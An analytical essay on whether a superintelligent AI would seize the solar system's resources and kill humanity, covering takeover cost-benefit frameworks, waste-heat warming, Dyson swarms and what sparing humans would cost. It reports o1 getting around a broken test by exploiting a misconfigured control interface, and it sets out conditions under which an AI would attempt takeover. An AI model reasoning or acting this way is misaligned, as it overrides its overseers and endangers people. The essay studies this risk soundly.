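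This is correct, but it doesn't establish how strong the remaining desire is. Suppose an AI has many goals it can fully satisfy and one linear goal with a weight of one in a million. The last billionth of sunlight is then worth 10⁻¹⁵ to it, the same as it was to the saturating agent. A messy collection of goals might also include a slight preference for leaving things as they are, which would be enough to cancel a gain that small.

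An agent can avoid the endless checking if it is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough instead of looking for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer that gets one point per paperclip and has a target expected score of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has no reason to count them again.

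### Tenacity

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay replies to people who, like Tipler, expect the Earth to be safe because resources are abundant elsewhere. He acknowledges that his reply assumes at least one superintelligence would try to use all the sunlight, rather than every one stopping at a few gigawatts. He gives several arguments for this assumption.

In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on computer security puzzles that required breaking into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In one test, a fault in the test setup kept the target program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test. It used the interface to list the programs there, briefly tried to repair the broken one, and then started a new copy with an instruction to print the flag.

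Yudkowsky thinks this was a natural result of how OpenAI trained o1. Training rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another route. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without anything like human passion. Someone could build a version that gave away pawns once it was sure to win, but it would be more complicated. He expects that training AIs on harder and harder problems, such as curing cancer, will make them even more tenacious.

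This is decent evidence that training produces persistence, but an agent can be persistent without having an unlimited goal. The o1 model worked hard to get one flag, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it went on to collect others. Stockfish will defend a pawn for fifty moves, but it doesn't try to start a second game or obtain a faster computer. A persistent agent with a small goal is dangerous if someone stands in its way, or if it can always use more resources to make itself more certain of success. Otherwise, it has no need for the whole Sun.

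Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that we can't infer much from agents that have never had the chance to be ambitious. An easygoing friend may seem to want very little, but he has never had the chance to take the universe's resources. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of the book's supplement, points out that many people who seem lazy will grab all the resources they can in a board game. Yudkowsky also suggests that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If training produces a goal with a hundred pieces, he thinks at least one piece will probably reward using a little more energy. He cites no experiment for this conjecture about what training finds.

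In his commercial argument, he imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI, and if OpenAI gave up, Meta or some start-up would continue. Companies have strong reasons to replace systems that won't work hard, as *Can we just make it lazy?* also argues. But a company wants a system that works hard for its customers, so an AI that abandoned them to fill the solar system with solar collectors would be as useless to the company as the one in the woods.

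### Successors that an agent cannot control

An AI with a limited goal might also create one that wants as much as possible. A satisficer that only aims to make nine paperclips could meet its target by building a maximiser, which will, on average, make at least as many paperclips as an agent that stops at nine. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a very lazy person for whom the laziest option, given the chance, might be to create a hard-working servant.

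They consider training an AI to avoid this by penalising it whenever it does more than a problem requires. They predict, as with the claim about simple goals, that this would change the AI only superficially, and that the change would not last as the AI became able to cure cancer and to modify itself. Their main reason is that they think "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder".

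A satisficer that wants ten paperclips could build a maximiser to make them, but this is only one of many plans that would meet its target. It has no reason to prefer that plan unless building a maximiser is easier than making ten paperclips. The plan is also risky, because the maximiser might turn against the satisficer.

Gans, an economist, thinks that this last danger could restrain even a maximiser. He starts from the "jungle economy", a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein without property rights. People are ranked by strength, and anyone can take everything held by those who are weaker. If an AI is stronger than all of them and still gains from the last unit of resources, it takes everything.

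Gans then supposes that the AI starts as the weakest agent and has to spend resources on each increase in strength. It will become the strongest if every increase brings in more resources than it uses. The AI has nothing at first, so it must also be able to make the first increase without spending anything, perhaps by persuading someone to help.

He also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Suppose a paperclip AI considers creating a specialist that seizes buildings for their metal. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want resources for its own purpose, so it would take the maker's resources too. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It still creates AIs that do research, because they gain no power over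 it, and it gets its materials through voluntary trade.

Gans discusses two ways the paperclip AI might still take over. First, it might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had enough power to finish the job, so it would keep gathering power, to its maker's detriment. This is the same reasoning as Bostrom's argument about counting paperclips, but here it makes a takeover less likely. Second, the AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goal. Gans accepts that this would make a takeover a risk again, and says his paper can't settle whether such self-improvement is possible.

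That concession matters because an AI could run thousands of copies of itself, which would probably share its goals, though a copy might want power only for itself. A superintelligence might also work out how to give a successor the right goals, even though humans had failed to. Gans's argument is most convincing for systems that can build something dangerous but can't yet control it. For those systems, it also counts against the lazy AI's plan to build a driven servant.

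### When a takeover would be worth attempting

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, shares Thorstad's concern about moving from the claim that power would be useful to an AI to the claim that it would attempt a takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he sets out what else must be true before an AI would try.

The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider plans that involve taking over. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, taking over the world wouldn't help someone who wants coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

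Finally, the attempt must be worthwhile on balance. Carlsmith lists five factors:

- **Satisfaction (S):** how good the AI's best option is if it does not attempt a takeover.
- **Ambition (A):** how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful one.
- **Inhibition (I):** how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing.
- **Failure aversion (F):** how bad a failed attempt would be for it.
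- **Probability of success (p).**

As a rough sum, the AI makes the attempt only if p(A − I) − (1 − p)F is greater than S.

For example, suppose that the linear and saturating agents from the table each already have a thousandth of the Sun's light. Neither has any inhibitions, and either would be left with nothing if it tried to take the rest and failed. The linear agent should try if its chance of success is above 0.1 per cent. The saturating agent also wants all the light, but it should try only if its chance is above 99.9 per cent.

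Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to another example from Bostrom, an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made at least one paperclip. Suppose the AI is already 99.9999 per cent sure that it has. Taking over could raise that probability by at most one in a million. If the attempt carried a 1 per cent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be about ten thousand times the gain.

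Other goals can also outweigh a small desire for more resources. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with family and also wants to make one paperclip. A month-long campaign of conquest would make the paperclip slightly more certain but would spoil the week. Developers might strengthen an AI's reasons not to seize resources by giving it things it wants that are easy to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests this for AIs that mostly want to help, but warns that it would stop being a safe solution once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

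Many useful tasks for AIs are local and short. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith says he sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that care about the unlimited future, although a customer might want an AI to help a company grow over five years. He thinks AIs could still develop long-range concerns by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might also try to minimise harm in the distant future.

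Rules against lying or killing could also limit an AI by making power harder to gain. The usual reply is that a clever enough agent will find a way to gain power that its rules don't cover. For example, an AI with a rule against killing might have no rule against designing another system that kills.

Carlsmith himself points out a weakness in all these replies. If an AI can take over very easily and in many ways, it can ignore the risk of failure and choose a path that its inhibitions permit. Even a tiny ambition may then be enough to motivate a takeover. He finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from certain, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. By then, many slightly weaker AIs would exist, and people could be using them to improve security and watch for trouble. If he is right, the first superintelligence might fail to take over, so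 how it weighs that risk matters a lot.

### Impatience

An agent that values the near future more than the distant future has less reason to expand. Suppose an AI values each year's results 5 per cent less than the previous year's. A probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star. The AI would value resources obtained then at less than a billionth of the same resources today, so it would send the probe only if the eventual return were enormous.

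But the same AI has a strong reason to act quickly in the solar system. The nearest large source of energy for it might be a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun that capture most of its light. If the AI built the swarm a year later, it would lose 5 per cent of the value it expected from the swarm, which is about a hundred million times more than it would lose by permanently giving up the Earth's share of sunlight. Even an AI that discounted future gains by only one part in a million per year would lose about two thousand times the value of the Earth's share.

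An AI in a hurry is dangerous to humans because the fastest way to build is unlikely to be the least harmful. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. An impatient AI would therefore give up more by keeping people alive than a patient one would, even though it would have less reason to want distant galaxies.

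Only extreme impatience removes both motives. An AI that cares about nothing beyond the next ten minutes has no use for a Dyson swarm that takes years to build. How short its horizon must be depends on how quickly it could gain and use power, which a more capable AI could presumably do sooner.

### One AI or many

A goal that needs few resources protects people fairly well if there is only one superintelligence, its goal stays modest, and it doesn't create a successor that wants more. If there are other superintelligences, one AI's modest goal doesn't restrain them. Yudkowsky compares this to human wealth. Some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, go on to accumulate far more.

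A larger group of AIs is more likely to include at least one expansionist, but the size of the group matters less the more alike the AIs are. If each AI independently had a 1 per cent chance of being expansionist, the probability of having at least one would be 63 per cent in a group of 100 and over 99 per cent in a group of 500. But the AIs would not be independent. Carlsmith expects systems trained by similar methods to resemble one another, in good ways or bad, and copies of one system to resemble one another most of all.

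One careful developer also cannot stop others from building expansionist agents. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) models funders willing to give up profit to support safe products. Gans concludes that they could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products that other firms release. His earlier argument that a paperclip AI may restrain itself by refusing to create a power-seeking specialist has a similar gap, because a person could create one directly. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, an article for VoxEU, he calls this the greater risk.

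The risk of failure can give an AI a reason not to try to take all the resources. A lone AI with an overwhelming lead can ignore that risk, but one surrounded by equals could lose everything by trying to take the Sun for itself. Rivals may therefore restrain an expansionist AI, unless they join it or start a war that people don't survive. In a reply to Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI with no concern for people might prefer to sell its services and buy what it wants, because peaceful accumulation would bring in nearly as much at less risk. Trade would then remove the motive for violence, but the AI would still have a use for every resource it could buy.

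## How taking the solar system's resources would kill people

An AI that had a use for every available resource would probably begin with those nearest its first factories, which would be on Earth. Premise 4 of the argument is that taking these resources would destroy what people need to live. Most of the case for this premise rests on ordinary physics, such as how hot a planet gets when industry on its surface gives off heat. But the case also assumes machines that nobody has built, and the engineering becomes more speculative as the AI's industry spreads away from Earth.

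### Land, water and dirty air

Land would probably run short first. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. Suppose an AI ran its industry on solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity. At 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre per day, the figure Benson-Tilsen and Soares use, panels over a tenth of the world's land would yield about 350 terawatts. Crops also take up about a tenth of the land. The AI might start in the deserts, which are sunny and need little clearing, but once it had covered a tenth of the land, it would need little more than three doublings to cover all of it. It could seize the farms or outbid the farmers for them, and either way the fields would stop producing food.

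Factories and computers also need cooling, often by evaporating water. Getting rid of 300 terawatts of heat this way would take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly as much as people now draw from rivers, lakes and wells worldwide. Near the coast, the AI could use seawater instead. The AI would not breathe air, so it would filter smoke only if the smoke damaged its equipment.

These harms could kill billions of people, mostly through hunger. But they begin in particular places, and some people could survive by moving, fishing or growing food indoors. Sienicki and Sienicki call for a separate argument for extinction, and one is needed here. A harm has to reach everywhere to kill everyone, and heat is the most likely to do so.

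### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how much a planet would warm if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times what humanity uses. It would therefore take about 12.6 doublings of energy use for industry to give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. To shed twice as much heat, the Earth would have to become hotter by a factor of the fourth root of 2, about 1.19. In general:

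warming = T × [(1 + H/S)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the temperature without the waste heat, H is the waste heat and S is the absorbed sunlight. The average surface temperature is 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, so the formula gives 54 degrees of warming when H equals S and 7 degrees when H is a tenth of S. A rougher version uses 255 kelvins, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, and gives 48 and 6 degrees.

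The table applies the formula to the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research, and adds two higher levels of heat.

| Waste heat (terawatts) | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Warming (degrees) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,300 | 9.0 | 6 | Global collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is rapid |
| 21,300 | 10.1 | 12 | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for humans |
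| 87,000 | 12.1 | 42 | The Earth starts to lose its water to space |
| 120,000 | 12.6 | 54 | Average surface temperature of about 69 °C |
| 240,000 | 13.6 | 91 | Average surface temperature above 100 °C |

The balance between heat gained and heat lost is well-established physics, but the exact temperatures are less certain. When Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on a forecast for heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while a detailed climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54. They think the formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out other changes to the climate. The oceans would delay the warming only briefly, because 120,000 terawatts of waste heat could at first warm the top hundred metres of the sea by about 25 degrees a year.

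Six or twelve degrees of warming would be a catastrophe, but people in cold regions might survive it. Even at 54 degrees of warming, a few might survive in the interior of Antarctica, where the average temperature is now around −50 °C, although a much hotter atmosphere would probably warm the poles more than the tropics. Another doubling of industry would leave them very little chance. If industry doubled every year, extinction could therefore come only about a year after a disaster that some people had survived.

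How soon this happens depends on the source of the energy. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by reflecting less light than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam consider the extreme case of perfectly black panels over the whole planet, which by their formula would warm it by about 27 degrees. Panels on that scale would cover every farm, so people would starve before the heat killed them. Nuclear reactors take up far less land, and all the heat they produce is additional. The deuterium in seawater could supply 120,000 terawatts for about four million years, if someone could build fusion reactors to burn it. Power beamed down from collectors in space would also add heat.

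Waste heat could kill people before it forced the AI to stop, because computer chips already run at 70 °C, though cooling them would be harder on a planet that hot. The AI could offset the waste heat by shading the Earth from the Sun. But once industry gave off as much heat as the Sun supplies, the shade would have to block all the sunlight, leaving none for crops.

### How fast automated industry could grow

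Balbi and Lingam estimate that energy use has grown by an average of 2 per cent a year since about 1800. At that rate, it would take about 315 years to double nine times, which would lead to six degrees of warming. Automated industry might grow much faster, because machines could build more machines without needing more workers.

*The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call a rough research note, describes three stages in which AIs first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology takes over. According to a summary of the note, the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

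Damon Binder, a physicist, reached a similar figure by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (July 2026) gives his main result as a doubling roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he expects machines to supply the labour because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

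Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder objected that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Growth is certainly slower now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of one component, the high-precision reducer, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, though that is 30 times the number manufacturers now make.

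Suppose that an AI's industry starts at one terawatt, runs on reactors, and uses energy in proportion to its output. If the industry doubles every year, its heat warms the Earth by six degrees after about 13 years and by 54 degrees after about 17. If it doubles every three years, the same warming takes about 40 and 51 years. Either way, a civilisation would have little time to respond, particularly if it had already lost control of the factories.

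An industry that began at humanity's present level of energy use would need 12.6 doublings to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and about 44 to match the Sun's whole output. This supports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view, given in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson swarm.

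### Burning the biosphere and mining the planet

Soares argues in the same essay that an AI would also burn living things for fuel. He thinks the extra energy would let the AI develop a little sooner, so its probes could reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

All the living matter on land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules, based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure of 100 million joules per square metre. That would meet humanity's present energy demand for about 24 years but run a 120,000-terawatt industry for only a day and a half, and the Sun gives off as much in 40 millionths of a second. Living things would be most useful as fuel early on, and an AI that began with good reactors might never burn them. If it did burn them all, people would starve rather than suffocate, because the burning would use up only about a thousandth of the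 oxygen in the air.

Mining could also kill people early, since stripping the top few metres of soil would end farming. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules. An industry running at 120,000 terawatts would need about 66 million years to supply that, but the Sun emits it in about a week. It would therefore be very hard for an AI to take the Earth apart before capturing much of the Sun's light, and people would almost certainly be dead by then.

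### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for capturing that light comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation could fairly easily send probes to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of aliens having done so. The probes need a lot of energy, so the plan begins with a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines could do all the work, as they presumably could under a superintelligence.

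The material for the swarm would come from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, compared with 63 million from Earth. Lightweight mirrors in orbit would focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. If half of Mercury's mass went into a sphere of mirrors as wide as the planet's orbit, each square metre would weigh about 3.9 kilograms, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

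Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions about the work:

- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable energy.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
- A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material into space. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
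- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more square kilometres. Six such rounds would cover the whole sphere. This fits their result, in which Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. They argue that the details hardly matter as long as each batch of collectors provides the power to make a larger one.

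Established physics tells us how much energy it would take to lift the material, but engineers have not established how to build a factory that copies itself on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves wonder how to cool the planet's core during the work. The blogger thequantummilkman, who admires their paper, also criticizes the design in the post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*.

Lifting away all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and on the assumptions above, nine times as much energy goes into processing or is lost. By a rough calculation, if all of the processing and lost energy became heat in the ground, and the surface glowed at 1,000 kelvins, Mercury would need more than 100,000 years to radiate it away. To finish in 31 years, the AI would have to do nearly all of the processing in orbit, or waste far less energy.

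An AI could also use much less material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the mirrors would most likely be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a stiffer frame. Without the frame, the film would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. At the same temperature and with the same waste, Mercury would need about 200 years to radiate away the heat from launching the film, or about 20 if the waste were a tenth as large. The 31-year demolition of Mercury looks doubtful, but an AI could block the Sun without taking the planet apart.

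### Losing the sunlight

A swarm inside the Earth's orbit would dim the Sun slowly at first and then very quickly, because most of the collectors would go up in the last few years. If the collectors sent no heat towards the Earth, the same formula gives a cooling of about 0.7 degrees for a 1 per cent loss of sunlight and about 7.5 degrees for a 10 per cent loss. The larger figure is more than the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. Growing seasons would shorten, and the remaining crops would get less light.

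With no sunlight at all, photosynthesis would stop at once, and people would have to live on stored food. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze over. If nothing replaced the Sun's heat, the air would cool by about two degrees a day at first, and much of the land would be below freezing within a week or two.

Heat from the collectors would probably replace some of the lost sunlight, because they can't hold on to the energy they capture forever and would give off most of it as infrared radiation. If they gave it off evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now. The result might be a dark planet with liquid oceans, where crops would fail because plants can't use infrared. If the AI instead pointed its radiators away from the plane of the Earth's orbit, the planet would freeze and crops would fail too.

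A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the Earth but would also radiate some of its own heat towards it. Peters (2025) calculated in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that a complete swarm of solar cells would warm the Earth by 140 degrees, as reported in Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also calculated that a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. People could survive that, but the AI would have to leave most of the Sun's energy uncaptured.

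Darkness would not necessarily kill everyone. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for everyone alive. Crops turn only about 1 per cent of the light they receive into food, so feeding everyone from plants grown under lamps would take about 80 terawatts, four times humanity's present energy use, and most people would starve. But three million people would need only about 30 gigawatts, the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. They could survive for as long as the AI left them their reactors, fuel and land, so premise 4 is most likely to hold if the AI takes several kinds of resources at once.

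### The gap that would let sunlight through

An AI could avoid all this by leaving a gap in the swarm. The size of the gap depends on how much of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. At the Earth's distance d, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth has a radius R and blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is 4.5 parts in ten billion, for a radius of 6,371 kilometres and a distance of 149.6 million kilometres.

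A fixed hole of that size would line up with the Earth only briefly each year, so a rigid shell that did not turn would need a slot running all the way round, as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun. If d is the Earth's distance from the Sun and R is the Earth's radius, the slot at that distance is a band 2πd long and 2R wide. It takes up 4πRd/(4πd²), or R/d, of the sphere. That is about 4 parts in 100,000, or some 94,000 times the hole's share.

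A swarm doesn't need the slot, because its collectors are separate and can turn. Each one could turn edge-on to the Sun as it passed between the Sun and the Earth, then turn back, so that a single gap followed the Earth around its orbit.

These sums treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. To let light from the whole Sun reach people on Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 kilometres across, or 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm. The fixed slot would grow to 0.7 per cent. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, and the AI would need a second layer of collectors farther out to catch it and bring its loss back down towards 4.5 parts in ten billion.

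The gap is physically possible, but an AI would have to create it deliberately by programming its collectors to turn. An indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to do so.

### Whether the asteroids would be enough

An indifferent AI could use the Earth's material as well as material from elsewhere, such as the asteroids, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to Tipler. Many people instead expect an AI to leave the Earth alone because there is so much material elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right about what the AI would eventually do, but the order in which it uses these resources also matters to the people living here.

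In some ways, the Earth is a poor place for an AI to expand. Material for use in space is much easier to get from an asteroid, which has almost no gravity. Waste heat also limits industry on the Earth. Even if the AI's machines could work at an average surface temperature of 100 °C, they could use less than a billionth of the energy that the Sun gives off. To use more, the AI would have to go into space.

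An AI that could build a self-copying machine might also launch it early and do the rest of its building in space. Armstrong and Sandberg consider machines that weigh anywhere from 30 grams, which is very speculative, to 500 tonnes, the mass of a fairly conservative design from 1980. The energy needed for 500 tonnes to escape Earth's gravity is about what humanity uses in two seconds, although real rockets need far more.

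However, the mines, power stations and factories are all on Earth at the start, so building here first might be faster, and an AI may have reasons to avoid delay. The asteroid belt also has less than a hundredth of the mass of Mercury, while the Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The partial swarm that Peters describes needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, which is more than 50 times the mass of the whole belt and, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for Mercury's composition, more than all the silicate rock in that planet. An AI that wanted this kind of swarm would need material from a larger planet, such as Venus or the Earth.

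The essay *On Eating the Sun* goes further and predicts that AI will turn most of the Sun into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. It suggests that using up the Earth would probably provide enough energy to work out how to do this. The Sun contains nearly all the matter in the solar system, but the essay offers no design for taking it apart, and this is the most speculative of these projects.

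A swarm of thin mirrors would need much less material. Its film would weigh about a seventh as much as the asteroid belt, so an AI could build the swarm from asteroids alone and still cut off the light that crops need.

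## What sparing humans would cost and whether an AI would care enough

An AI could keep people alive by leaving a gap in its swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth, slowing its industry on Earth, or moving people somewhere safe. Sparing them would mean giving up a share of the resources it could otherwise obtain. Most people who have tried to estimate that share think it is tiny, but they disagree about how reassuring that is.

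### A low price is not a reason to pay

The Earth receives about the same share of the Sun's light as $77 is of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the wealth of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky says that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would need a reason, and an AI would also need a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, even though it would be giving up so small a share.

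Yudkowsky says he means the comparison only as a reply to the argument from the size of the solar system, not as a claim that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted it. Random generosity would not help either, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

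Arnault could refuse to give one person $77 because eight billion people could ask for the same, and paying them all would take $616 billion. An AI would not have that reason to refuse, since a single gap in the swarm would let in sunlight for everyone. But Yudkowsky is right that an AI that gave people no weight would not leave a gap for them, however little sunlight it would lose. His comparison doesn't establish whether a real AI would give people no weight at all.

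Christiano thinks the debate should be about that. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. If so, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing people they hardly care about, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

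### Why delay is the main cost

If a patient and ambitious AI spared humans, the sunlight it gave up would be a very small part of its loss. Most of the loss would come from starting later.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a civilisation could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even a signal sent today at the speed of light can only reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is:

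3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. He finds nearly the same proportion for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. The figure assumes the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that it might not hold if the universe's expansion isn't accelerating.

The reachable region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even at the lower figure, an AI that started a year late would lose 200 billion of them, or about 6,000 for every second of delay. The AI would therefore give up no more by letting people keep the whole Sun forever than by starting a fifth of a millisecond late.

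An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share of its resources by sparing humans, but for different reasons. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so a year's delay would lose about 2 parts in ten billion of its remaining light. Leaving Earth its sunlight would lose another 4.5 parts in ten billion, for a total of less than a billionth.

Sparing people would slow an AI down because building as fast as possible would probably make the Earth too hot to live on. Christiano guesses that keeping the planet habitable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who share MIRI's expectations about how quickly AI will advance should probably expect a delay of hours or days. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the delay would probably be less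 than a month and very likely less than a year.

### Earth, shelters or uploads

The delay depends on what the AI preserves. It could keep the Earth habitable, let the planet overheat while people live in shelters, or keep people only as uploads (brain scans run as software). Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, shelters would take less than that, and uploads might use only about a trillionth. On Ord's figures, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days. The other two delays in this table are illustrative.

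| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| People as uploads | 2 days | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

Keeping people alive in shelters could plausibly set the AI back by about a month. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take 80 terawatts, only 8 per cent of the output of a 1,000-terawatt industry. If the industry doubled every year, giving up 80 terawatts from then on would set it back by about six weeks. At 1,000 terawatts, waste heat would have warmed the Earth by only about 0.6 degrees, so people would still be alive to move into shelters. If the AI could wait until its industry reached 10,000 terawatts, the setback would be about four days, although by then the Earth would be nearly six degrees warmer. These estimates leave out the work of building the shelters and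 moving eight billion people into them.

An AI that cared about people only slightly might choose whichever way of sparing them used the fewest resources, which could be uploading them. Many people would not regard that as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over. Living in shelters would also be bleak, since the oceans might be boiling outside.

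Building the shelters might not delay the AI by even a month. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes a civilisation's spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improves its chance of success by that much. A patient AI might therefore spend years preparing anyway, and could build the shelters during that time.

The same arithmetic can also give the AI a reason not to spare people. If leaving them alive added one chance in 5 billion that the AI would lose everything, its expected loss would be as large as that from a year's delay. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the danger from humans well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources for security. This seems reasonable only for an AI that has already won, not one that is still fighting.

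### How much weight is enough

Suppose an AI gives human survival a weight of w and its own projects a weight of 1 − w. Let R be the share of its attainable resources that it spends on those projects, and let H be 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. The AI maximises:

U = (1 − w)R + wH

An AI that puts weight w on human survival and 1 − w on resources scores 1 − w if it kills everyone and keeps all the resources. If it spares people and gives up a fraction c of the resources, it scores (1 − w)(1 − c) + w. Sparing them is better if w is greater than (1 − w)c. When w and c are both tiny, the AI spares people roughly when w is greater than c.

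If sparing humans delays the AI by a month, it will spare them only if w, the weight it gives them, is more than about one part in 60 billion. The argument for extinction therefore doesn't need the AI to be perfectly indifferent, because it would also kill them at any weight below that threshold. But the range of weights that would lead a patient AI to kill people for their resources is extremely narrow.

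This formula treats human survival as worth a fixed share of everything the AI could have. An AI might instead value people at a fixed amount, in which case their survival would matter less by comparison the more stars it could reach. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose this AI 8 billion points, as much as it gains from 8 million stars. The reader thinks the AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. On Ord's figures, however, a delay of about 20 minutes would lose it 8 million stars, so it would not wait a month.

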